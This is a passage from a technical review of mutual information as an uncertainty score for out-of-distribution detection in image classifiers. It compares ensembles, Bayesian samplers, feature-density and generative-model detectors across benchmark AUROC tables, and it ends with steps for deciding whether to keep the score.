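| One network, temperature-scaled | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Dropout, 100 passes | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field inference, 100 draws | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
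| 10 linear heads on one backbone | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |

The deep ensemble's MI beat the single network in every column. The gain was largest on far-OOD images for ImageNet (0.041) and smallest on near-OOD images (0.006). The gain of 0.016 on CIFAR-10's far-OOD images is the least certain of the four, because it is about the size of the single network's standard deviation across runs (0.014).

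Xia and Bouganis found the opposite with five ResNet-50 networks and 200 ImageNet classes, where MI did worse than the entropy of one network. The two ensembles performed about equally well, with MI reaching an AUROC of 0.820 on iNaturalist in Xia and Bouganis's test and 0.820 averaged over iNaturalist and Textures in *probly*. The single networks differed more, with 0.896 in Xia and Bouganis's test and 0.779 in *probly*. The comparison is rough because the number of classes, the training and the OOD images also differed, but it suggests that MI's large win on ImageNet in *probly* is due in good part to the single network's poor performance.

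The results for the temperature-scaled network support the same conclusion. Adjusting the temperature, a single number, closed more than half of the far-OOD gap on ImageNet and put the single network slightly ahead of the ensemble on near-OOD images. Training time also matters, since Hofman and colleagues needed roughly 3 hours to train a single model on ImageNet and about 25 for an ensemble-based method.

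We also can't credit the gains to disagreement alone. The ten networks in this table beat one network when scored by MI, but they might have beaten it by more if scored by their average entropy, as five networks did for Xia and Bouganis. The *probly* results suggest that an ensemble scored by MI is usually a better detector than one plain network, but they don't show that MI is the right way to score the ensemble.

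Samplers that need less compute than an ensemble rarely beat the single network. Dropout's MI was clearly worse than the single network's score on CIFAR-10 and about level with it on ImageNet. Mean-field inference was worse in all four columns, though only by 0.001 on ImageNet's far-OOD images. Surprisingly, the Laplace approximation matched the ten-member ensemble on ImageNet, even though it builds on a single trained network. On CIFAR-10 it fell slightly below the plain network. One possible reason for the ImageNet result is that the ensemble was not very diverse, since all its members started from the same trained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning.

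However, more diversity doesn't guarantee better detection. The benchmark includes a CIFAR-10 ensemble trained to make its members' weights as large as the training data allow, so that their predictions should disagree on other kinds of input. Its AUROC was 0.879 on near-OOD images and 0.914 on far-OOD images, both lower than the ordinary ensemble's.

The ten linear heads on one CIFAR-10 backbone did no better than chance. This is mostly because fitting a linear softmax layer to fixed features, with a penalty on large weights, is a convex problem with a single best solution, so training moves all ten heads toward the same weights. Their remaining disagreement comes from the randomness of training and carries little information about the input. The heads' predictions were still fine, since they did as well as a full network when Hofman and colleagues let each method abstain on the images with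 the highest total uncertainty.

### Different scores from the same members

Raina and Schmah ran a fairer test of the formula, using small training sets, in which they kept the members fixed and changed only the score. For MNIST they trained a small convolutional network with mean-field inference, and for CIFAR-10 a ResNet-18 whose prior they built from weights trained on ImageNet. They drew 500 models from each approximate posterior. The table gives AUROC averaged over four OOD datasets. In the last column, the score is the largest logit after averaging the logits over the 500 models, and low values are flagged as OOD.

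| Training images | MI | Total entropy | Entropy, one network | Largest average logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.468 | 0.892 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.733 | 0.935 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.794 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 0.687 | 0.912 | 0.905 | 0.926 |

On MNIST, both scores from the sampled models were far better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than the entropy of one ordinarily trained network. This is good evidence for Bayesian methods when data are scarce, but some of the gap may reflect poor training of the baseline. With 500 images, the ordinary network was 84% accurate, compared with 93% for the Bayesian one, and its entropy was usually lower for letters from other alphabets than for digits (AUROC 0.145).

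MI beat total entropy only with 500 MNIST training images, and the win came from one dataset, cursive Japanese characters, where MI had an AUROC of 0.861 and total entropy had 0.753. Total entropy was ahead on the other three datasets, and with 1,000 training images the two were level on the Japanese characters. MI can therefore be the better choice when there is very little training data, but one dataset at one training-set size is weak evidence for a general rule.

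On CIFAR-10, MI performed poorly, while total entropy from the same 500 models slightly beat the single network. MI's AUROC was 0.79 on house numbers and 0.78 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.61 on scenes and 0.56 on textures, the two datasets that total entropy detected best.

MI failed on textures at strict thresholds. Its FPR@95 was 55%, with OOD inputs as the positive class, so a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the textures leaves 45% of the CIFAR-10 photographs unflagged, which is far better than chance. But its AUROC was only 0.564, which means that at stricter thresholds, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 55%, it caught at most 25% of the textures, whereas random guessing would catch 27%. Many photographs must therefore have had higher MI than the textures, which sat in the middle of the ranking. This would be expected if the sampled models gave flat predictions on textures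 and disagreed confidently about difficult CIFAR-10 images. Plotting MI against average entropy would test that explanation.

Raina and Schmah blame the prior, which was a single normal distribution for each weight on CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two on MNIST. They argue that a richer prior with several peaks lets the posterior express more uncertainty. But both components of the MNIST mixture are centred on zero, so it has only one peak, with heavier tails than a single normal distribution. The approximate posterior in the MNIST experiment was also a single normal distribution per weight, so the mixture prior could not have given it a more complex shape. The two experiments also differ in architecture, pretraining and images. The prior may still be the cause, but showing that would require testing both priors on the same data.

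### Average entropy against MI on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared scores across many more samplers. They used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, with five seeds per method, and tested how well each method separated ordinary test photographs from artificially corrupted versions at the second of five severity levels. These corruptions lower accuracy by 27%. The classes stay the same, so a benchmark that defines OOD by label would count all of these images as in-distribution.

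The main ranking can mislead readers looking for evidence about MI, because for each sampling method it reports the best of fourteen ways to turn the sampled predictions into a score. The top method was a "shallow ensemble", which has one backbone with several heads. With MI as its score, it did only about as well as a single network, and on CIFAR-10 it matched the single network or did worse.

In the same study's direct comparison of the two parts of total entropy, average entropy, which is supposed to measure noise in the data, was almost always better than MI at detecting the corrupted images. MI did notably well at predicting how much human annotators disagreed about an ordinary image, which average entropy is supposed to predict. Both findings follow from the strong correlation between the two scores.

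The gap between average entropy and MI depended on the sampler. With a Gaussian process as the last layer, average entropy performed clearly better. With dropout, MI performed about as well as average entropy under mild corruption, but worse as the corruption became more severe. Flat predictions could also explain this, since heavy corruption makes the prediction from every dropout pass uncertain.

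Severe corruption destroys information in a photograph and makes the image more ambiguous, so average entropy ought to rise. A defender of MI could fairly raise this point, but it is weaker at the severity used here, because Mucsányi and colleagues consider the human labels still valid at that level. People can still recognise the objects, and the added uncertainty comes mostly from the network. However, this experiment tests sensitivity to image quality, and the results of Xia and Bouganis are the better guide to unfamiliar classes.

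### A case where MI beats confidence

The most interesting result in MI's favour comes from combining two sets of figures in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. The networks are small vision transformers, pretrained without labels and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and four members per ensemble. The paper's main comparison of detectors uses MSP, and a separate analysis uses MI:

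| Members | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.766 | none |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.825 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 0.828 | not reported |

For the deep ensemble, MI improves on MSP by 0.033. The MSP figures are averages with standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.004, and the MI figures come from one run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the seed. The singular value ensemble gains only 0.011. A user could also have got the same improvement by changing the ensemble members instead of the score, since LoRA-Ensemble reached 0.828 with MSP.

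It is unclear why MI does well here. CIFAR-100 has many classes close to those of CIFAR-10, such as pickup trucks, buses and tanks. An ordinary truck could lead different members to confident but different answers, which would raise MI. Total entropy also rises when members disagree, so it might have improved on MSP by as much. The result therefore shows that MI beats MSP, but not whether it is better than total entropy.

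*probly* also compares MI with another score computed from the same ten trained networks of the deep ensemble. Hofman and colleagues took the lowest and highest probability that any network gave each class, then calculated the difference between the largest and smallest entropy possible within those limits. This score beat MI in all four settings without any retraining, so the networks' predictions contained information about unfamiliar images that MI did not use. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.918 on near-OOD images and from 0.928 to 0.952 on far-OOD images. On ImageNet, it rose from 0.783 to 0.800 on near-OOD images and from 0.820 to 0.828 on far-OOD images.

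### Other measures of disagreement

MI does hold up well against other measures of disagreement. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, derive a whole family of them. A scoring rule is a loss that grades a predicted probability distribution once the true label is known. For any such loss, they define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss one should expect from using the averaged prediction when one of the members is actually right. Three common losses give three scores:

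| Loss | Epistemic score |
|---|---|
| Log loss | MI |
| Brier score | Variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes |
| Error rate | Average amount by which a member's top probability exceeds its probability for the ensemble's top class |

In tests on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, MI detected OOD inputs better than variance or the score based on the error rate. This held for every OOD dataset and all three samplers, which were five-member ensembles, dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. For the ensemble with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.860 for MI, 0.852 for variance and 0.762 for the score based on the error rate.

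The last score does badly because it is zero whenever all members favour the same class, however much their probabilities differ. For example, it is zero whether two members give the same class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60 or both give it 0.99. Many familiar and unfamiliar images therefore score zero, and the score can't separate them.

Variance did almost as well as MI on CIFAR-10 but sometimes much worse on ImageNet. With dropout in an EfficientNet classifier and house numbers as OOD images, MI had an AUROC of 0.969 and variance only 0.580. ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably explain the difference, because variance can be small even when members disagree, if each spreads its probability over many classes. If two members are each certain of a different class, MI is 0.693 nats and the summed variance is 0.5. If each member instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, with none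 in common, MI is still 0.693 but the variance falls to 0.005.

Hofman and colleagues conclude that their experiments confirm MI's strong performance at OOD detection, but they didn't compare it with entropy, MSP or energy. Later results for the same architecture are a reason for caution. A single ResNet-18 in the *probly* benchmark reached 0.872 on near-OOD images, slightly above the 0.860 of this five-member ensemble. That network had trained for twice as many epochs and at a much higher learning rate. The near-OOD images may not be identical, but training one network better seems to help about as much here as adding four networks and scoring their disagreement.

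### A density in place of disagreement

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, developed by Mukhoti and colleagues, uses feature density instead of disagreement between predictions. They reported that it performed as well as deep ensembles on several tests with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while requiring about as much computation as one network.

Later tests by others support this for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet:

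| Test in *probly* | Feature density, one network | MI, ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 0.681 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 0.798 | 0.820 |

On ImageNet's near-OOD images, the density did worse than the single network's ordinary uncertainty score, which had an AUROC of 0.777. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the density was the weakest of the 18 methods they tested on corrupted ImageNet photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675.

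The number of images per class may be part of the problem. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, but ImageNet has only about 1,280 training images per class, too few to determine how the features vary together. The fitted Gaussian therefore depends heavily on the correction the software applies. By contrast, a ResNet-18 produces 512 features, and CIFAR-10 has thousands of images per class. The method also relies on a special form of training that keeps different inputs apart in feature space, and both ImageNet tests started from existing weights.

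The Mahalanobis method, another feature-based detector, came first in the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, but it was the only method trained on the same corruptions, at the same severity, as the test. Its lead vanished at the next severity level. A feature-space detector can do just as well as an ensemble with much less computation, but a result on CIFAR-10 may not hold on other datasets. For nine of the benchmark's thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.5 or less.

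### Abstaining and choosing what to label

Some evidence about MI comes from abstention tests, in which the classifier may decline to answer and hand the input to a person. These tests measure how well MI helps avoid errors, and most of the errors are on familiar inputs, so neither good nor bad results show how well MI detects OOD inputs.

There is a theoretical reason to expect MI to do poorly at abstention. Hofman and colleagues grade a score by the average loss on the inputs the classifier keeps, taken over all possible rates of abstention. They prove that the best strategy is to reject inputs in order of expected loss, with the highest first. If one trusts the members' predictions, the expected log loss is total entropy, and the expected error rate is one minus the MSP of the averaged prediction. MI is only part of the expected loss. An example with two members shows what it leaves out:

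| Members' probabilities for class one | Expected error | Total entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | 20.5% | 0.507 | 0.143 |

Rejecting by MI would discard the second input first and keep the one on which the classifier can only guess.

Mucsányi and colleagues found that, for deep ensembles on ImageNet, disagreement scores were among the worst at predicting which answers were wrong. For another method, which predicts the noise in its own outputs, they did as well as the other scores.

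Aldomà and colleagues combined abstention with OOD detection when they discarded the most uncertain images from a mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. MI gave the weakest results in this experiment, although it could have done better than the theory suggests. The theory assumes that the averaged prediction is reliable, but every prediction for a house number is wrong. If the five members had disagreed mainly about the house numbers, rejecting by MI would have removed these errors first. The result is therefore stronger evidence against MI than a poor result on CIFAR-10 images alone would be.

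MI was designed for choosing which examples to label, but its results on this task are less favourable than its reputation suggests. In *probly*, Hofman and colleagues found that on two tabular datasets, choosing by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing by epistemic uncertainty, and most methods did no better than random choice. The most successful rule was to label the examples for which one network's top two probabilities were closest. Total uncertainty was also at least as good as epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10, though the difference was smaller. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is because total uncertainty includes aleatoric uncertainty, which is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. They also caution that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not the principle of choosing by it. Bickford Smith and colleagues got better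 classifiers with MI using simple models that allow exact inference, which fits this second explanation.

### Wins, ties and losses

The final table sorts the OOD detection results by whether MI did better than, worse than or the same as the alternative, counting a difference in AUROC below 0.01 as a tie. Cells with two values give the result for near-OOD images, then far-OOD images. The alternatives in the "one network" rows use that network's ordinary uncertainty score unless the table names another.

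| Outcome | Data and members | Alternative | MI | Alternative's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | CIFAR-10, ten networks | One network | 0.901, 0.928 | 0.872, 0.912 |
| Win | ImageNet far-OOD, ten networks | One network | 0.820 | 0.779 |
| Win | ImageNet, ten networks | Feature density | 0.783, 0.820 | 0.681, 0.798 |
| Win | MNIST with 1,000 images, 500 draws | One network's entropy | 0.904 | 0.733 |
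| Win | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, four networks | MSP of a four-network ensemble | 0.825 | 0.792 |
| Tie | ImageNet near-OOD, ten networks | One network | 0.783 | 0.777 |
| Tie | CIFAR-10, ten networks | Feature density | 0.901, 0.928 | 0.899, 0.935 |
| Tie | MNIST with 500 images, 500 draws | Total entropy, same draws | 0.867 | 0.858 |
| Tie | MNIST with 5,000 images, 500 draws | Total entropy, same draws | 0.953 | 0.956 |
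| Loss | MNIST with 1,000 images, 500 draws | Total entropy, same draws | 0.904 | 0.918 |
| Loss | CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images, 500 draws | Total entropy, same draws | 0.687 | 0.912 |
| Loss | 200 ImageNet classes, five networks | Average entropy, same networks | 0.835 | 0.881 |
| Loss | 200 ImageNet classes, five networks | One network's entropy | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| Loss | CIFAR-10, 100 dropout passes | One network | 0.838, 0.894 | 0.872, 0.912 |
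| Loss | CIFAR-10, ten linear heads on one backbone | One network | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.872, 0.912 |

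## Changing the score or adding a second one

MI fails for several different reasons, and each proposed repair addresses only one of them.

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| MI treats the averaged prediction as the truth | Compare the members with each other |
| Flat predictions keep MI low | Compare logits instead of probabilities |
| The members are too alike | Train them to disagree |
| The members confidently agree on an unfamiliar input | Add a score for the input itself |

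### Comparing members with each other

MI measures how far each member's prediction lies from the average. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* objects that this treats the average as the true model. Under the posterior, any single member could be the true model, and the average may match none of them. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the average predicted probability of heads is 0.5, which is wrong for both coins.

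The paper therefore uses the expected pairwise KL divergence, which Malinin and Gales had already proposed as a measure of ensemble diversity:

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{m'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_{m'}) = \mathrm{MI} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p_m)$$

The last term, called reverse mutual information, is never negative, so the pairwise divergence is at least as large as MI. The two scores can rank inputs differently:

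| Members' probabilities for class one | MI | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.193 | 0.416 |
| 0.999 and 0.6 | 0.161 | 0.649 |

MI is higher for the first pair, whose members predict opposite classes, but the pairwise divergence is higher for the second. This is because KL divergence grows with the ratio between the two members' probabilities, and in the second pair one member assigns class two a probability of 0.001 while the other assigns it 0.4.

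*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample formula that divides by $M(M-1)$ instead of $M^2$. With two members, this doubles the score. The ranking within one ensemble stays the same, but the identity with MI no longer holds, and a threshold set under one convention is wrong for the other.

The pairwise divergence has no upper limit, $\log M$ or otherwise, and it is infinite if one member gives zero probability to a class to which another gives a nonzero probability. Programs avoid this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, but the choice of that number affects the score. The score also depends heavily on probabilities that are too small to check for accuracy on an ordinary test set.

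Scoring inputs by the pairwise divergence between members does not fix the failure on flat predictions. When the members' probabilities differ by small proportions, reverse mutual information is about equal to MI, so the pairwise divergence is about twice MI and ranks inputs the same way. For example, MI is about 12 times higher for an ID input with members at 0.95 and 0.70 than for an OOD input with members at 0.55 and 0.45, which is the wrong order. The pairwise divergence is 0.131 for the ID input and 0.010 for the OOD input, so it also ranks them in the wrong order, by a factor of 13.

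The 2023 paper tested both scores on ImageNet classifiers. Its OOD images came from ImageNet-O. It also used ImageNet-A, whose photographs show known classes but were chosen because a network misclassified them. The table gives AUROC:

| Members | Test images | Total entropy | MI | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate HMC samples | ImageNet-O | 0.609 | 0.675 | 0.689 |
| Dropout passes | ImageNet-O | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
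| Networks differing in the last layer | ImageNet-O | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| Different pretrained networks | ImageNet-O | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| Approximate HMC samples | ImageNet-A | 0.677 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Dropout passes | ImageNet-A | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| Networks differing in the last layer | ImageNet-A | 0.819 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| Different pretrained networks | ImageNet-A | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

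The pairwise divergence beat MI in seven of the eight rows, though in one of them by only 0.001. Both datasets consist of images that fooled a network, which puts entropy at a disadvantage, so the table supports preferring the pairwise divergence to MI more strongly than it supports preferring it to entropy.

Schweighofer and colleagues later tested ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on 16 pairings of ID and OOD data from ordinary datasets. Total entropy and a variant that adds the pairwise divergence to average entropy did best. Disagreement scores did worse overall and were best on only one pairing, with small ImageNet photographs as ID and house numbers as OOD. With two other architectures, the best score was average entropy, which contains no disagreement term.

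Disagreement did better than entropy on CIFAR-10 images with moderate artificial corruption, but the advantage disappeared at the highest severity. It may therefore be useful for detecting a gradual loss of image quality. For unfamiliar classes, the reasons to prefer entropy still hold when the pairwise divergence replaces MI.

### Disagreement between logits

Flat predictions have similar probabilities even when the logits behind them are quite different. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, therefore compares the members before the softmax. For each member, take the logit $z_m$ of the class that the averaged prediction favours, and replace it with a tiny positive number if it is negative. The score is then

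$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_m \eta_m^2}, \qquad \eta_m = \frac{z_m}{\sum_j z_j}$$

The score equals $M$ when all the logits are the same and approaches 1 when one is much larger than the rest, so low values flag an input as OOD. The formula comes from *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019), which applied it to models of the inputs rather than to classifiers.

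Here is a constructed example with two members and two classes:

| Input | First member's logits | Second member's logits | Top-class probabilities | MI | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 6 and 3 | 5 and 4 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.050 | 1.98 |
| OOD | 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.55 and 0.52 | 0.0003 | 1.60 |

MI is far higher for the ID input, but it should be higher for the OOD input. $D$ is lower for the OOD input, as it should be, because one member's top logit is three times the other's.

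But the ID logits are actually further apart, with a gap of 1 between 6 and 5 compared with 0.8 between 1.2 and 0.4. A little algebra explains why $D$ still gets the order right. If $\bar z$ is the mean of the members' logits and $s^2$ is their variance, then

$$D = \frac{M}{1 + s^2/\bar z^{\,2}}$$

$D$ falls when the logits spread out, but also when they are small. If the spread were the same for every input, $D$ would rank inputs exactly as the average logit does, and a low top logit is a good OOD signal by itself. In the small-data experiments of Raina and Schmah, the largest average logit beat both MI and total entropy at every training-set size. Raina's comparison doesn't include the largest average logit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to disagreement. Computing it from the same members would answer this.

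Raina trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with mean-field inference, and drew 500 models from each. The table gives AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets. In-distribution inputs are the positive class.

| ID data | OOD data | MI | Total entropy | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.958 (29%) | 0.988 (6%) | 0.981 (9%) |
| MNIST | Letters from many alphabets | 0.960 (19%) | 0.998 (1%) | 0.994 (1%) |
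| MNIST | Japanese characters | 0.973 (15%) | 0.973 (16%) | 0.978 (12%) |
| MNIST | Letters A to I | 0.954 (25%) | 0.960 (22%) | 0.959 (22%) |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.948 (34%) | 0.967 (22%) | 0.968 (16%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 (54%) | 0.903 (51%) | 0.898 (44%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.937 (42%) | 0.945 (37%) | 0.953 (26%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.939 (44%) | 0.949 (37%) | 0.950 (34%) |

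Logit disagreement missed fewer OOD inputs than MI on all eight datasets. Its AUROC was about the same as total entropy's, but in the CIFAR-10 tests it missed fewer OOD inputs than total entropy on every dataset, with the largest improvement on scenes. Total entropy was slightly ahead on three of the four MNIST tests. Raina gives no error bars, so the differences of 0.001 in AUROC mean little. Two variants, using the entropy of the weights $\eta_m$ and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits, gave nearly the same results, as expected, since for small spreads both depend almost entirely on the same ratio $s/\bar z$.

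Adding the same number to all of a member's logits changes $D$ but not the member's predictions, a weakness that MI lacks. If every logit in the OOD row were 10 higher, $D$ would rise from 1.60 to almost 2.00, and the OOD input would look more familiar than the ID one. The training labels do not determine the overall level of the logits, so it depends on the prior and on how training went. Raina also multiplied the standard deviations of the last layer's weights by 100 on CIFAR-10 to make the sampled models vary more, and another user would have to choose this factor again.

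### Training members to disagree

A new formula can't help if the members are identical, because every measure of disagreement is then zero. One remedy is repulsive training, which rewards the members for making different predictions:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \frac{1}{M}\sum_m L(w_m) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}\bigl[\mathrm{MI}(x)\bigr]$$

Here $L(w_m)$ is the usual training loss of member $m$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward, and $\nu$ is the collection of inputs on which the members should disagree. Some methods replace MI with another measure of disagreement.

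The designer has to choose a $\nu$ that does not contain ordinary training images. Otherwise, the reward works directly against the loss, and the members learn to disagree about familiar inputs. Anumasa and colleagues, for example, used blurred satellite images. *Out-of-distribution detection for regression tasks* (2020) compares sampled functions by their values at randomly drawn inputs, and also needs a simple input distribution to represent OOD data.

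No choice of $\nu$ covers every kind of unfamiliar input. Random noise is easy to produce, but members can learn to recognise noise and disagree about it while still agreeing about an unknown animal. Inputs closer to the training data are more relevant, but disagreement about them can spread to difficult ID images and cause false alarms. A fair test therefore needs OOD inputs that differ from those in $\nu$. Testing on blurred images after training on blurred images would show only that the members had learned to disagree about blurred images.

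Another approach spreads out the weights instead of the predictions, which seems to avoid the choice. In 2025, de Mathelin and colleagues proposed weight-entropy maximisation, which seeks the most spread-out distribution $q$ over the weights that still fits the training data. In outline, the objective is

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[L(w)] - \lambda H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the weights, not of the class probabilities. Mean-field inference already has a term that rewards this entropy, but it also has one that pulls the weights towards the prior. Without that pull, the weights can spread further in directions that the training data leave open.

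Spreading the weights doesn't necessarily spread the predictions, since some weight changes leave every output the same. When a change does affect the output, the network's architecture determines which inputs it affects. The choice of unfamiliar inputs is therefore implicit in the architecture, and nobody has checked that it suits the task. In the *probly* benchmark, training for large weights made detection slightly worse, and Kirsch's search for varied sub-models inside one network gave mixed results.

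Repulsive training changes what MI means. Members may disagree because the data don't determine the answer or because the training objective rewarded disagreement, and MI can't distinguish these causes. This may be acceptable in a detector that does well on separate test data, but it weakens the case for interpreting MI as a measure of missing knowledge. Aldomà and colleagues also object that even fully diverse members can't exceed the $\log M$ limit, but this is less serious because MI rarely gets near it.

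### Modelling the inputs themselves

No formula based on class probabilities can tell an unfamiliar animal from a dog if every member confidently classifies both as dogs. Aldomà and colleagues propose modelling the inputs as well as the labels:

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(x \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

The first factor, the density of the input under the training distribution, should be low for the animal whatever the classifier predicts. The classifier supplies the second factor.

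In an abstention test with CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, Aldomà and colleagues found that multiplying the classifier's confidence by the true input density worked much better than using confidence alone. They present this result as an upper bound that no deployed system can reach, since nobody knows the true density of photographs.

The improvement mostly shows how useful a perfect OOD detector would be. The networks were about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10 images and always wrong on house numbers, which made up a fifth of the test images, so their overall accuracy was about 54%. Any method that removed exactly the house numbers would raise it to about 68%.

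Even a good density estimate would need rescaling before being combined with a classifier. With ten classes, the logarithm of the top probability lies between −2.30 and 0. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an average difference of 0.1 nats per number changes the log density by 307 nats. The unscaled product of the density and the top probability would therefore rank images almost entirely by density. A low product could also mean an unfamiliar input, an ambiguous one or a poorly trained classifier, with no way to tell which from the product alone. Aldomà and colleagues accept this last objection, and also that accurate density models are hard to train.

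### When unfamiliar images get high likelihoods

Models that learn the distribution of images often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) used flow matching, a recent training method, to train continuous normalising flows, which learn a reversible path from random noise to images and can calculate the density of any image. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, using low density to flag OOD images gave an AUROC of 0.105, which means that the house number had the higher density in about 90% of pairs containing one image from each dataset.

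Reversing the score would work here but not in general. Using low density as the score gave an AUROC of 0.980 with house numbers as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and 0.496 with CIFAR-10 as ID and photographs of faces as OOD.

Simplicity is part of the reason. The images with the highest densities in these experiments had plain, constant backgrounds, and most house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs. An input can also have a high density without being typical. For 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, density is highest when every number is zero. The log density there is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical draw, but draws almost never fall near that point. Researchers disagree about how far this effect explains the failures, and some attribute them to errors in the learned models.

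An ensemble of generative models might help if its members disagreed about the density of unfamiliar images. One such score, named WAIC after a statistical criterion, subtracts the variance across members from their mean:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p(x \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p(x \mid \theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters of one generative model, and a low value marks an input as OOD. Bomatter and colleagues trained five flow-matching models on CIFAR-10. Against house numbers, WAIC had an AUROC of 0.332, better than 0.105 but still worse than chance. The variances for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers overlapped heavily, so the models did not disagree more about the unfamiliar images. With house numbers as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD, WAIC reached only 0.745, compared with 0.980 for a single model's density.

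Bomatter and colleagues suggest that flow-matching models give more stable densities than the older flows for which other researchers proposed WAIC. If so, the ensemble members are too alike, as in some classifier ensembles. Bomatter and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato had more success with disagreement in 2019. They sampled the weights of variational autoencoders, which generate images from a small set of hidden variables, and applied the score $D$ to the density that each model gave an image. The table gives AUROC:

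| ID data | OOD data | Density, one model | WAIC | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | MNIST digits | 0.557 | 0.541 | 0.921 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.814 |
| Eight kinds of clothing | The other two kinds | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.693 |

The $D$ column is for the version that samples all the weights, except in the last row, which uses the better version, with half of the model fixed. These are large improvements over a weak baseline. For the second row, the single flow-matching model that Bomatter and colleagues trained on house numbers scored much higher, at 0.980. The two studies therefore do not support a general rule that ensembles of generative models recognise unfamiliar images, and the modest result on held-out clothing shows that near-OOD inputs remain difficult.

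Bomatter and colleagues' own detector uses a single flow but not its density. It runs the flow backwards from the image to noise and checks whether the resulting values are normally distributed and independent, as they should be for an ID image. The AUROC was 0.946 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but only 0.671 against faces. The method also wrongly flags some CIFAR-10 images with large plain backgrounds.

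Modelling a classifier's features, as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty does, takes less computation than modelling the input pixels. But Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) point out in *Unified uncertainty calibration* that classifiers tend to discard information that is irrelevant to the known classes, and that information may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input. A separate model of the inputs is therefore worth considering when feature-space scores fail.

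### Deciding whether to keep MI

Nobody needs to train an ensemble just to compute MI for OOD detection. An ensemble may well improve detection, but average entropy or averaged energy can capture that benefit without measuring disagreement. Someone who already has an ensemble can decide what to do with MI in five steps:

1. **Compute the alternatives.** Calculate MI, average entropy, total entropy and averaged energy from the same members, and add a feature-space score from one of them. The test data should include the ambiguous and rare ID inputs that the system will meet, and several kinds of OOD input.
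2. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** Set each threshold at the 95th percentile of that score on held-out ID inputs, a common choice according to Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz. Each score then flags about 5% of ID inputs, and the user can count how many OOD inputs it catches.
3. **Drop MI if it adds nothing.** This is the right choice when MI catches fewer OOD inputs than average entropy and few that average entropy misses. It should also be the default when no realistic OOD examples are available for testing, because MI has lost too many comparisons for anyone to rely on it untested.
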